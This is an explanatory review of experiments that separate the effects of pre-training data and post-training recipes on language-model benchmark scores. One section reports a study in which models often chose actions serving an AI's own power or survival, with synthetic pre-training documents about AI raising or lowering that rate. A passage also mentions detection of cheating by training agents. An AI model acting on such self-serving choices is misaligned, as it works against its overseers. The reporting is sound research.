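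The number of documents containing an answer mattered, as well as whether it appeared at all. In the models with about 2 billion parameters, accuracy from memory was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five.

These figures compare different questions rather than models trained on different text, so some of the gap could come from the unsupported questions being harder. One of them asks who won "last year's" women's college basketball title, which is unanswerable without a date. The last row of the table offers a rough check, because the model is given the passage and does not need to recall the answer. In that row, the success rate on supported questions is about 1.2 times the rate on unsupported ones, compared with nearly 8 times when the model answers from memory. Difficulty therefore probably explains only a small part of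 the gap. Gu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference in the last row to knowledge from pre-training, though harder questions could also produce it.

A stricter test would be to delete the supporting documents, retrain the model and check which answers it no longer gives. *NanoKnow* includes a list of those documents, so the experiment is feasible.

### More text, and more computing

The best figures on the effect of data volume come from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a low-budget project at Tsinghua University that trained several 2-billion-parameter base models on consumer graphics cards. Five of the models share their first 439 billion tokens, then continue for different lengths on a second, shuffled mixture. The scores below are for the base models, before any post-training.

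| Total tokens | Computing cost | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag | Average of 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 499 billion | $2,160 | 49.7 | 47.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| 559 billion | $2,470 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 61.3 | 53.2 |
| 679 billion | $3,100 | 54.0 | 42.3 | 62.6 | 54.0 |
| 919 billion | $4,370 | 54.8 | 56.0 | 63.6 | 55.5 |
| 1.4 trillion | $6,890 | 56.2 | 55.7 | 63.3 | 56.0 |

Nearly tripling the pre-training text raised the MMLU score by 6.5 points. The score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, hardly changed. The GSM8K score fell by six points at one step and then rose by fourteen, so a difference of a few points between single runs on that test is weak evidence.

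Even here, the kind of text changed along with the amount. The second mixture makes up roughly a tenth of the text in the smallest run and two thirds in the largest, and it has more mathematics than the first (18.3 per cent against 7.2), more code, and some instruction data.

The effect of computing is harder to separate from the effect of text volume. By a standard estimate, training takes C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so with N fixed, 2.8 times the text requires 2.8 times the computing. When a developer credits a lead to "more web text", the lead could come from useful information in the additional pages or just from longer training.

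An experimenter can hold the amount of training compute constant by repeating the smaller collection until the token counts match. Tice and colleagues did something close to this in one comparison. They removed text about AI, then sampled some of the remaining documents again to bring the total from 453.5 billion tokens to 500 billion. However, the faster forgetting after word-for-word repeats suggests that repetition has its own effects.

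### One recipe on successive checkpoints

None of the comparisons so far applies the same post-training to base models with different pre-training. One way to do this with little compute is to apply one post-training recipe to several checkpoints from a single pre-training run.

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on individual tasks, using 6,000 examples per task. On some tasks, such as HellaSwag, the base model improved during pre-training and fine-tuning added nothing at any checkpoint. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the base model never improved, but later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after identical fine-tuning. The additional pre-training had improved the model in a way that the base model's score didn't show.

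This makes looking for the gap in the base models a weaker test of the pre-training explanation, because differences in pre-training can cause a gap after post-training even when the base models score the same on the benchmark. The evidence is limited to a small model and narrow fine-tuning, with no preference optimisation, and MNLI does not test factual recall.

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to a 7B model, reinforcement learning and open-ended answers. Its benchmark contains 7,000 practical tasks taken from web pages. One task is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment, and an answer fails if it leaves out the 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond. An 8B judge model checks each answer for any failure serious enough to stop someone from achieving the goal. It agreed with the majority verdict of human annotators in 80.5 per cent of 200 test cases.

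In one experiment, checkpoints from the pre-training of Olmo 3 7B each received the same supervised fine-tuning and then the same reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points to every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points to the checkpoint at 10 per cent of pre-training and 20.3 points to the final one. Since the fine-tuning gains differed by at most two points, identical post-training widened the gap between those two checkpoints by roughly 15 points or more.

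This gap widened when both models received the same alignment. It should have closed if general-purpose alignment were the only source of open-ended gaps. The result may not carry over to AlpacaEval or Chatbot Arena, because the judge checked whether instructions would work, which is a stricter standard than whether a reader likes them. The tenfold difference in pre-training is also large, though the 32B versions of Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 differ about sixfold.

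Those 15 points appeared only when reinforcement learning was applied to a mature base model, so they should not be attributed to pre-training alone. Most of them would not have appeared with a recipe that used only fine-tuning. Experiments that train each of several base models with each of several post-training recipes can measure this kind of dependence.

### The same text in a different order

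Checkpoints differ in how long they have trained. To avoid that problem, Luo and colleagues trained a second version of their largest model on the same amount of text, from the same pool, in a different order. Within each source that had quality scores, they ordered the documents from lowest-rated to highest-rated. They also kept the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) constant for the last 29 billion tokens and averaged the weights of six late checkpoints.

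They then fine-tuned both models identically on a broad instruction mixture from Tülu 3, in three runs with the examples in different orders. The table shows the reordered model's lead over the shuffled one, in points.

| Benchmark | Lead as base model | Lead after identical fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tests | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| MMLU | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| HellaSwag | −0.1 | +7.3 |
| GSM8K | +4.0 | −0.7 |
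| HumanEval (programming) | +10.4 | −1.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −2.6 | −4.6 |

On average, about two thirds of the base-model gap remained after post-training, but the gaps on individual benchmarks were much less stable. The MMLU gap grew, while the leads on GSM8K and HumanEval disappeared. The GSM8K lead returned when the team used fine-tuning data focused on mathematics, at 1.8 points with one mixture and 2.0 with another, so whether there was a lead on GSM8K depended on the post-training data.

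Much of the average lead after fine-tuning comes from HellaSwag, and without it the lead shrinks to about 0.7 points. Both models scored about 63 on HellaSwag before fine-tuning, then 51 and 44 after it. Drops this large probably reflect a change in how the models answered, or in the testing procedure, which the team adapted for fine-tuned models.

Each order had only one pre-training run, and the three repetitions varied only the fine-tuning, so the results do not show how much two pre-training runs of the same recipe would differ by chance. The comparison also changes the order, the late learning rate and the averaging at the same time. Luo and colleagues warn that benchmark questions may have leaked into the late, high-quality text, which would favor the reordered model. They doubt that leakage explains an advantage that persists through fine-tuning, but they did not test this.

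### Adding one per cent of text about AI

Tice and colleagues made a narrower change to the pre-training text, to test whether its descriptions of AI systems affect how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They trained one base model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most mentions of AI removed. For two more models, they added synthetic documents, about one per cent of the tokens, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival.

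The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time on the scenarios that had guided the synthetic documents. The rate was 31 per cent for the model trained without the AI text, 51 per cent for the model trained with the added bad examples and 9 per cent for the model trained with the good ones. The good examples also reduced the rate from 40 to 6 per cent on 1,503 scenarios for which the team had written no documents, so the model had not just memorised answers.

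All four models then received the same full post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, but this did not remove the difference made by a small amount of relevant pre-training text. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model pre-trained with good examples.

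The added documents had a much smaller effect on general capabilities, reducing the average score across seven common benchmarks by at most 4 points. Text on one subject can thus greatly change behaviour on that subject while leaving broad test scores roughly unchanged, which fits the *NanoKnow* evidence that coverage matters more than volume. But 4 points is more than twice the gap between the two Puro base models. An average can also hide a larger loss on one test, so this result doesn't rule out a visible drop in factual recall or instruction following.

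In this experiment, the model with added examples of bad behaviour was worse than the ordinary one before post-training but better after it. Identical post-training can therefore reverse a gap between base models, as well as shrink or widen it. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

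Training-data attribution tries to get similar information from a single model, without training another one. The usual method compares gradients. The gradient for a piece of text is a list with one number per weight, which describes how to adjust the weights to make that text more probable. If the gradient g(d) for a document points in a similar direction to the gradient g(q) for a benchmark question and its answer, training on the document also makes the answer more probable. For a small training step of size η, the error on the question changes by approximately

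−η · g(d) · g(q),

where the product of the two gradients is a sum over all weights. Adding up these estimates for every document on a topic, or from one source, suggests how much that part of the corpus contributed to a benchmark.

For single documents, the scores are noisy for several reasons:

- One document has a tiny effect among billions, so small errors in the estimate can swamp it.
- A gradient for a 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Nobody can store that for 97 million documents, so researchers compress the gradients and lose information.
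- They usually compute gradients at a few saved checkpoints, while the true effect depended on the weights at the moment when the document came up in training.
- If fifty pages contain the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, although the fifty together are essential.

Averaging over many documents reduces random error. If the errors are independent, the average over 10,000 documents has a hundredth of the error of a single score. Averaging does not reduce shared biases, such as a tendency to favor documents that merely look like the test. Gu and colleagues note in their review of this research that even BM25, a keyword-search formula that does not use the model, is a strong baseline for finding the relevant training examples.

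Training on documents closely related to a benchmark may also do little to raise the score. *How2Everything* continued training Olmo 3 on 10 billion tokens in which chosen how-to pages appeared zero, one, three, six or ten times, then tested the model on tasks drawn from those pages. For the 7B model, ten appearances reduced perplexity on the pages from 10.4 to 1.4, which means the model could predict them almost word for word. Its success rate was 14.0 per cent on tasks from pages it had not seen, 17.3 per cent after one appearance and 16.5 per cent after ten. *NanoKnow* found that recall of short answers kept improving with frequency in the training data, but producing a procedure that works requires more than remembering a page.

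Attribution also describes only the model it is applied to. If a developer had left out a group of documents, other text would have taken their place, and comparing two models requires knowing the benchmark score with that replacement text. A high attribution score is a good reason to run the retraining experiment, but not a substitute for it.

### Small models

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and there is direct evidence that the effect of a text depends on model size. In the experiment with invented facts, one exposure raised the probability of the right answer more in the 7B model than in the 1B model. In the *How2Everything* experiment, one appearance of a page added 3.3 points for Olmo 3 7B and 6.0 for Olmo 3 32B. A difference in text that produces a two-point gap between small models could therefore produce a wider gap between large models,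 or none if both already answer the questions correctly.

The smallest models can also give misleading results. Nanochat models with 561 million parameters answered fewer than 1 per cent of the supported Natural Questions items from memory, compared with about 20 per cent for the 1.9B models. Gu and colleagues suggest that the small models lack the capacity to memorise. But when the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the small models still got only 2 to 3 per cent right, while the 1.9B models got about half. The small models fail at answering questions even with the answer in the prompt, so their scores are very little evidence of what they learned from the web.

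## Experiments that change post-training and hold the base model fixed

The reverse experiment trains copies of one base model, B, with two post-training recipes, R₁ and R₂, and measures the difference in benchmark scores, S(B, R₁) − S(B, R₂). Both chat models have the same pre-training, so differences in pre-training data can't explain the gap. The same change of recipe might produce a larger or smaller gap with another base model.

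These experiments are fairly quick to run. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days pre-training Olmo 3 32B, including mid-training, and about 9 days post-training it into Olmo 3 Think. Many developers also release a base model alongside the chat model they made from it, so outsiders can compare the two or post-train the base model with their own recipe.

### Scores after each stage

The Allen Institute made two chat models, Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, from the 7B base model. Instruct answers without first reasoning at length. Ettinger and colleagues tested both models after each post-training method. The table gives their scores for short-answer recall (PopQA), exam questions (MMLU), following checkable instructions (IFEval) and responding to open-ended requests (AlpacaEval).

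| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | PopQA | MMLU | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 66.9 | – | – |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 16.5 | 67.1 | 81.7 | 21.8 |
| Instruct, after preference optimisation | 20.7 | 69.1 | 82.0 | 43.3 |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 69.1 | 85.6 | 40.9 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 20.8 | 74.9 | 77.9 | 43.9 |
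| Think, after preference optimisation | 24.7 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 50.6 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 77.8 | 88.2 | 52.1 |

The first row has gaps because the team's test suite for base models leaves out the other three benchmarks. The suite also uses a different format for MMLU, so the 66.9 is only roughly comparable with the scores below it, and the eight-point gain from fine-tuning for long reasoning is approximate. The team then built Instruct on the resulting Think model rather than directly on the base model. Fine-tuning for direct answers lowered the MMLU score from 74.9 to 67.1, probably because the model no longer reasoned at length before answering.

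Preference optimisation nearly doubled the Instruct model's AlpacaEval score and added two points on MMLU. It added 27.5 points on AlpacaEval and 2.9 on MMLU in the 32B Instruct model. Some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect judges' preference for responses of a certain length and style.

Reinforcement learning had its clearest effect on IFEval, raising Think's score by 12.3 points and Instruct's by 3.6. Instruct's MMLU score didn't change, its AlpacaEval score fell slightly, and its PopQA score fell by 6.6 points. Most of these changes are larger than the noise between repeated tests of one model, but that noise doesn't include chance differences between training runs.

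PopQA scores rose with preference optimisation and fell with reinforcement learning in both chat models, at both sizes. The rises were between 3.9 and 4.8 points, or more than 500 questions each. A model is unlikely to learn that many obscure facts from preference pairs and then lose most of them in the next stage, so the way the models answer has probably changed. The scorer seems to give credit for an accepted answer anywhere in the response. If so, a longer response has more chances to include one.

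The team later extended the 32B Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same data. Scores rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a harder test of instruction following, and by one point on MMLU. They fell by one point on PopQA and by five on AlpacaEval. More of the same post-training can improve one open-ended skill while making another worse.

Post-training does not always help with open-ended requests either. In *How2Everything*, Chang and colleagues tested the small model OLMo 2 1B on practical instructions. Its success rate rose from 1.6 per cent after the main pre-training stage to 6.4 per cent after mid-training, and was 6.0 per cent after post-training.

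The finished 7B models, Olmo 3 Think and Instruct, share the same pre-training but differ by 8.7 points on MMLU and 9.6 on PopQA. The MMLU gap is wider than the 7.6 points by which Olmo 3 Think trails Qwen 3 8B. Someone who saw only the final scores could easily have attributed the difference between Think and Instruct to better web text.

### Changing the instruction data

To choose the fine-tuning data for Think, Ettinger and colleagues ran smaller trials on a fixed OLMo 2 checkpoint. Fine-tuning on 100,000 reasoning examples gave scores of 52.4 on MMLU and 35.7 on IFEval. Adding up to 100,000 instructions with checkable constraints raised these to 64.1 and 70.4. Adding verified answers from the SYNTHETIC-2 dataset instead raised MMLU to 66.5, while replacing the original code examples with another set lowered it to 48.0. MMLU scores therefore varied by 18.5 points when only the fine-tuning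 data changed. The constraint instructions are unlikely to have taught the model exam facts, so they probably helped it finish its reasoning and state an answer in the required form.

Similar trials for Instruct fit the alignment explanation better. MMLU scores stayed between 49.9 and 53.4 across nine mixtures. Adding real user conversations from WildChat raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, but MMLU by only 1.9 points.

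*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, covers a much wider range of recipes. It gave each agent a small base model, one target test, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours to find data, write the training code and hand in a trained model. Agents could not train on test items or substitute another model, and if an AI judge detected cheating, the run received the base model's score. The benchmark used seven tests and four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for newer agents on the same tasks.

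| Average over four base models | GPQA (science exam) | GSM8K (mathematics) | Function calling | Creative writing | All seven tests, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, standard prompt | 8.5 | 20.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Base, prompted with examples | 22.6 | 45.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 18.1 |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.5 | 41.0 | 75.9 | 7.8 | 23.2 |
| Trained by Grok 4.5 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 1.5 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
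| Trained by Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4 | 68.9 | 47.1 | 36.1 | 32.9 |
| Developers' own chat models | 36.2 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 70.2 | 51.1 |

Creative-writing scores, assigned by a language model, range from 1.3 to 70.2 with the base models unchanged. The Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 rows differ by 22 points on writing but only 1.3 on the science exam. Across the whole table, exam scores range from 8.5 to 36.2, but putting examples in the base model's prompt closes about half of that gap.

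The averages conceal a lot of chance variation. The function-calling score of models trained by Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of 17.8 points over three runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the benchmark, describes the overall score as a measure of broad post-training competence, but each run targeted a single test. Such narrow training can beat general-purpose alignment on the targeted test. An agent brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89 per cent on function calling, while Google's own chat version scored 67. The table is therefore good evidence of how far post-training can move a score, but weaker evidence of what a broad alignment programme does.

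### FuseChat

*FuseChat* (Wan, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an older experiment often cited for the idea that alignment mostly affects conversation. It started from OpenChat-3.5-7B, which was already a chat model, and tried to add the strengths of five others with up to 72 billion parameters. For each of the five, it compared that model's token probabilities with OpenChat's on every training example, kept whichever set predicted the reference answer better, and trained a copy of OpenChat to reproduce the sets it kept. It then merged the five copies into one model.

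The control for FuseChat was OpenChat fine-tuned on the same 95,000 dialogues without the other models. It scored 14.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 6.88 out of ten on MT-Bench, while FuseChat scored 17.2 and 7.38. On six general benchmarks, the control averaged 54.9 and FuseChat averaged 57.0.

Wan and colleagues report these as improvements of 18, 7 and 3 per cent, and attribute the smaller gain on the general benchmarks to training data that concerned alignment, not general knowledge. Much of the contrast depends on how the gains are calculated. The 3 per cent is relative to the original OpenChat, not the control, and 18 per cent of a low score is a small number of points. Compared with the control, FuseChat gained 2.7 points on AlpacaEval and 2.1 on the general benchmarks.

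More than half of that general gain came from GPQA, where the score rose from 30.3 to 37.4. All the reported GPQA scores match fractions of 198, the number of questions in GPQA's hardest subset, so the rise is probably 14 more correct answers. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 31.3 to 31.7. Learning from models up to ten times its size barely improved OpenChat's exam knowledge. This supports the explanation Wan and colleagues gave, but they did not test it by training a version on knowledge-heavy data.

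### Partway between the base and the chat model

A base model and the chat model made from it have the same architecture, so one can subtract their weights. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, used this to turn post-training down like a dial. If W_B stands for the base weights and W_I for the chat weights, they built models with weights

W(λ) = W_B + λ(W_I − W_B).

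Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the chat model, and λ = 0.5 puts every weight halfway between the two, with no further training. The study tested nine values of λ for 18 models on 21 language tasks, such as classifying text, extracting names and answering multiple-choice questions, with solved examples in the prompt. It also used AlpacaEval.

| Model | Base, tasks with examples | Chat, tasks with examples | Best mixture (λ) | Change in AlpacaEval from chat model to best mixture |
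|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 (0.25) | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 (0.5) | −15.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 (0.5) | −10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 (0.625) | −0.9 |

On the tasks with examples, the base model beat the chat model in nine of the 18 pairs and lost in the other nine. In every pair the best score came at some λ below 1, and in 17 of them a mixture beat both the base model and the chat model. The same mixtures did worse than the chat model on AlpacaEval. A developer can therefore raise scores on the tasks with examples and lower the AlpacaEval score by weakening the post-training, without any new data.

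The trade-off is not strict, because AlpacaEval scores in the larger models often level off well before λ = 1. At λ = 0.625, Llama 2 70B lost at most 1 per cent of its AlpacaEval score and gained 5.9 per cent on the other tasks. The gains are somewhat inflated, because İrsoy and colleagues chose the best λ on the same tasks they report.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports another set of merging experiments, which give little support to the idea that post-training damages knowledge and that mixing in earlier weights repairs it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B were each blended with the model they came from, and even a small share of the older weights made both worse, OpenThinker3-7B badly so. A third model, OpenThinker-7B, improved slightly. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that heavy training had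 moved the weights too far for mixtures of old and new to work well. An İrsoy-style mixture may also be better at following the pattern of examples in a prompt without recalling anything more.

### Where base models win

In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared three stages of Tülu 3 8B on 18 tests. The Allen Institute built Tülu 3 8B on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Higher scores are better in every row below.

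| Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 15.3 | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.1 | 13.1 | 10.4 |
| Alpaca (open-ended instructions) | 14.5 | 52.4 | 57.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 38.1 | 26.7 | 35.2 |
| AbstainQA (declining when unsure) | 62.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Variety of movie reviews | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Feng and colleagues used earlier research to pick nine tests on which they thought a base model might help. The base model came first on only three: AbstainQA, the variety of its reviews, and picking random numbers. It lost on poetry, factual accuracy and the range of opinions it could express. It won on BIG-Bench Hard and on a test of reasoning about graphs, where the researchers had expected it to do worse.

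The knowledge rows are weaker evidence that post-training adds knowledge than the doubled PopQA score suggests. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so the base model's score of 5.1 is below what blind guessing would earn. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the scorer could read, and the same problem may have held down its PopQA score.

A fairer test gives the base model solved examples and the tuned model plain instructions. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) did this in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* with Llama 2 and Mistral models, training 90 instruction-tuned versions. Across tasks, the tuned models' scores correlated significantly with those of their prompted base models. On tasks unlike anything in the tuning data, the tuned and base models did about equally well, and the tuned models solved no task that the base models could not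 solve with examples.

The team also trained a model to write its own solved examples before answering, then gave those examples to the untuned base model. The base model could use them, even for some kinds of task missing from the tuning data. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take these results to mean that pre-training sets the limits and that tuning mainly helps a model understand what it is being prompted to do.

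That seems right for their models, but a correlation across tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because tuning could add ten points to every score without changing it. The models were also tuned on rewritten language datasets in the style of 2022, without reinforcement learning. By comparison, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B rose from 6.7 to 44.3 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition between fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, with no change to its base model.

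### Gains and losses question by question

A model's average score can stay the same while it loses some correct answers and gains others. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared models' answers to individual questions before and after further training, using nearly 30 before-and-after pairs and 12 benchmarks. They count a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly only before the training, and as gained if it answered correctly only afterwards.

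Lucky guesses need a correction. Suppose a test has k options per question, and accuracy is a before training and a′ after it. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, each k − 1 wrong guesses come with about one lucky one, so the share of lucky answers before training is (1 − a)/(k − 1). A lucky answer turns into a wrong one with a probability of about 1 − a′. If F is the observed share of right answers that became wrong, as a fraction of all questions, the corrected figure is

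F_true = F − (1 − a)(1 − a′)/(k − 1).

A model can score 70 per cent on a four-option exam both before and after post-training even though 15 per cent of the questions go from right to wrong and another 15 per cent go from wrong to right. Chance explains 3 per cent of the questions in each direction (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so the model has really lost 12 per cent of the questions and gained another 12 per cent.

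Harmon and colleagues found that general instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means 10 to 20 per cent. Forgetting was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved sizeably. Training base models to reason produced larger gains in mathematics and logic, but caused moderate forgetting on questions about knowledge and high forgetting on questions about culture. Forgetting was generally lower in larger models.

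Some of these losses come from how the models answered rather than from lost facts, as the team points out. One model trained on code answered general questions with a program that contained the answer. Another gave the number when the question asked for a letter, and a mathematics model sometimes produced text in random languages. The team used a language model as a judge to catch such cases in some of its tests. The models also sampled their answers with some randomness, so a few answers would switch between right and wrong even if the same model were tested twice.

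### How knowledge scores move without new facts

Answer format is the simplest of these effects, and it can be very large. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. The base models in *PostTrainBench* averaged 8.5 with the standard prompt, and 22.6 when the prompt included examples and left out the conversation markers. On GSM8K, the standard prompt already included ten solved problems, so most of the rise from 20.4 to 45.0 seems to come from removing the markers. Post-training that teaches a model to work with those markers would look like a gain in science and mathematics. Rank and colleagues found that even their best agents did not consistently beat the base models prompted with examples.

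Reasoning before answering also helps. A comparison using Qwen 3 32B isolates this effect almost perfectly, because the model's weights, and therefore its stored knowledge, are the same with reasoning on or off. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, turning reasoning on raised its score from 85.8 to 88.8 on MMLU and from 25.9 to 30.7 on PopQA. Reasoning can help on MMLU because some questions need calculation and the model can rule out options as it writes. The gain on PopQA is more surprising, because its questions need little working out. Perhaps writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. Post-training that teaches a model to reason can raise a recall score by several points.

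A chat model can also decline to answer. Suppose two developers post-train the same base model, and both chat models can answer 300 of 1,000 short-answer questions correctly without guessing. On the other 700, a guess is right one time in ten. Model A always guesses. Model B declines 500 of the 700 and guesses on the rest.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 370 | 320 |
| Wrong | 630 | 180 |
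| Declined | 0 | 500 |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 37% | 32% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 37% | 64% |
| Correct minus wrong, per 100 questions | −26 | +14 |

Models A and B have the same factual knowledge, but A leads by five points on plain accuracy, which somemight credit to its pre-training. If each wrong answer subtracts a point, as on AA-Omniscience, B leads by 40. SimpleQA's F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly, is 37 for A and about 43 for B.

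Measured willingness to answer can also change greatly. In the Tülu 3 comparison, the AbstainQA score fell from 62.9 for the base model to 44.4 for the aligned one, while PopQA accuracy rose. Both changes would be expected if the model had learned to attempt more questions, although Feng and colleagues do not break the scores down into wrong and declined answers. The score on CoCoNot, a safety test, rose from 11.9 to 53.1 over the same stages, so improvement on that test did not bring better judgement about when to admit ignorance.

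Web search also changes what a recall benchmark measures. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scores 79.3 on SimpleQA and 14.1 on PopQA, but Ettinger and colleagues gave it web search only for SimpleQA.

### Teaching new facts after pre-training

Raghavendra and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can teach a model chosen facts, in their case about 100 recent news events, and that the model can use them in a further step of reasoning. Ordinary post-training data, though, do little to teach facts that nobody chose to include. Feng and colleagues tested Tülu 3 on WikiDYK, which covers obscure facts from Wikipedia, and the score rose from 1.7 for the base model to 3.9 for the aligned one. FuseChat's nearly unchanged MMLU-Pro score is consistent with this.

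To add knowledge of a whole field, developers usually train the model further on a large collection of text from that field, much as in pre-training. Harmon and colleagues measured the resulting forgetting in Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba built from general base models. Forgetting was low to moderate and spread across subjects, but considerably greater in the mathematics models. The new training rarely improved performance outside its field.

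Instruction-tuned models that were then trained briefly on small sets of reasoning examples forgot little, but they also gained little outside mathematics. Results with larger sets varied. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mixture, mostly had low to moderate losses, while models trained on code alone lost a lot. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong form, so the drop in scores overstates how much knowledge the models lost. Nobody has yet measured these two effects separately for a training recipe of realistic size.

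## Experiments that cross base models with post-training recipes

Experiments that change one stage at a time can't show how much of a gap comes from a recipe suiting one base model better than another. Measuring that takes at least four chat models, made by putting each of two base models through the same two recipes.

### Splitting a gap into parts

Suppose two developers have released chat models Aa and Bb, where the capital letter stands for the base model and the small letter for the post-training recipe. As before, S(p, q) is the score of base model p after recipe q. The gap is S(B, b) − S(A, a). The other two combinations, Ba and Ab, usually don't exist until a researcher trains them. Once all four scores are known, the gap splits exactly:

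S(B, b) − S(A, a) = P + Q + I.

- P = S(B, a) − S(A, a) is the pre-training term, the gain from changing only the base model.
- Q = S(A, b) − S(A, a) is the post-training term, the gain from changing only the recipe.
- I = S(B, b) − S(B, a) − S(A, b) + S(A, a) is the interaction, the amount by which the change of recipe helps B more than it helps A.

The interaction is positive if the new recipe improves the new base model more than it improves the old one. It can be negative if, for example, the new base model and the new recipe fix the same formatting errors, so that using both is little better than using either alone.

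The credit each stage gets depends on the order of the swaps. Going from Aa to Ba to Bb credits P to pre-training and Q + I to post-training, while going from Aa to Ab to Bb credits P + I to pre-training and Q to post-training. The interaction I is added to whichever stage is swapped last, and the scores give no reason to prefer either order. The Shapley split averages the two orders, crediting P + I/2 to pre-training and Q + I/2 to post-training.

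Here are two sets of invented scores.

| Invented example | Knowledge test | Open-ended test |
|---|---|---|
| Aa | 55 | 20 |
| Ba | 65 | 24 |
| Ab | 57 | 38 |
| Bb | 68 | 50 |
| Gap between Bb and Aa | 13 | 30 |
| Pre-training term P | 10 | 4 |
| Post-training term Q | 2 | 18 |
| Interaction I | 1 | 8 |
| Credit to pre-training, base model swapped first | 10 | 4 |
| Credit to pre-training, recipe swapped first | 11 | 12 |
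| Average credit to pre-training | 10.5 | 8 |
| Average credit to post-training | 2.5 | 22 |

On the knowledge test, the order hardly matters, and pre-training accounts for 10.5 of the 13 points. On the open-ended test, post-training accounts for 22 of the 30 points on average, but pre-training's share is 4 points in one order and 12 in the other. Someone who trained only Ba would conclude that the base model hardly mattered for open-ended answers, while someone who trained only Ab would attribute 40 per cent of the gap to it.

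Halving the interaction is a convention, so a report of the two averages should also give the interaction. Its share of the gap also depends on the scale. The interaction makes up 27 per cent of the open-ended gap in points, but 18 per cent if the same four scores are converted to log-odds, which stretch differences near 0 and 100 per cent.

### Cross-tuning

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied where the cognitive biases of chat models come from by training each of two base models on its own instruction data and on the other's, a method they call cross-tuning. The base models were the Allen Institute's OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. The instruction data were Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations that goes with OLMo, and Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks that goes with T5. The researchers trained each of the four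 combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the newly added weights, for a total of 12 models.

The experiments tested 32 biases, mostly by asking two versions of a question. To test anchoring, one version asks the model what share of some resources it would allocate to a purpose. The other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where positive values mean the model's answer shifts in the direction people's answers usually do.

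Each model thus has a list of 32 scores. The team used the silhouette score to measure whether models in the same group have similar lists. If a model's average distance is x to the other models in its group and y to the models in the other group, its silhouette is (y − x) / max(x, y). The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when models are on average no closer to their own group than to the other.

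| How the 12 models are grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, separate scores for each scenario |
|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By a clustering algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

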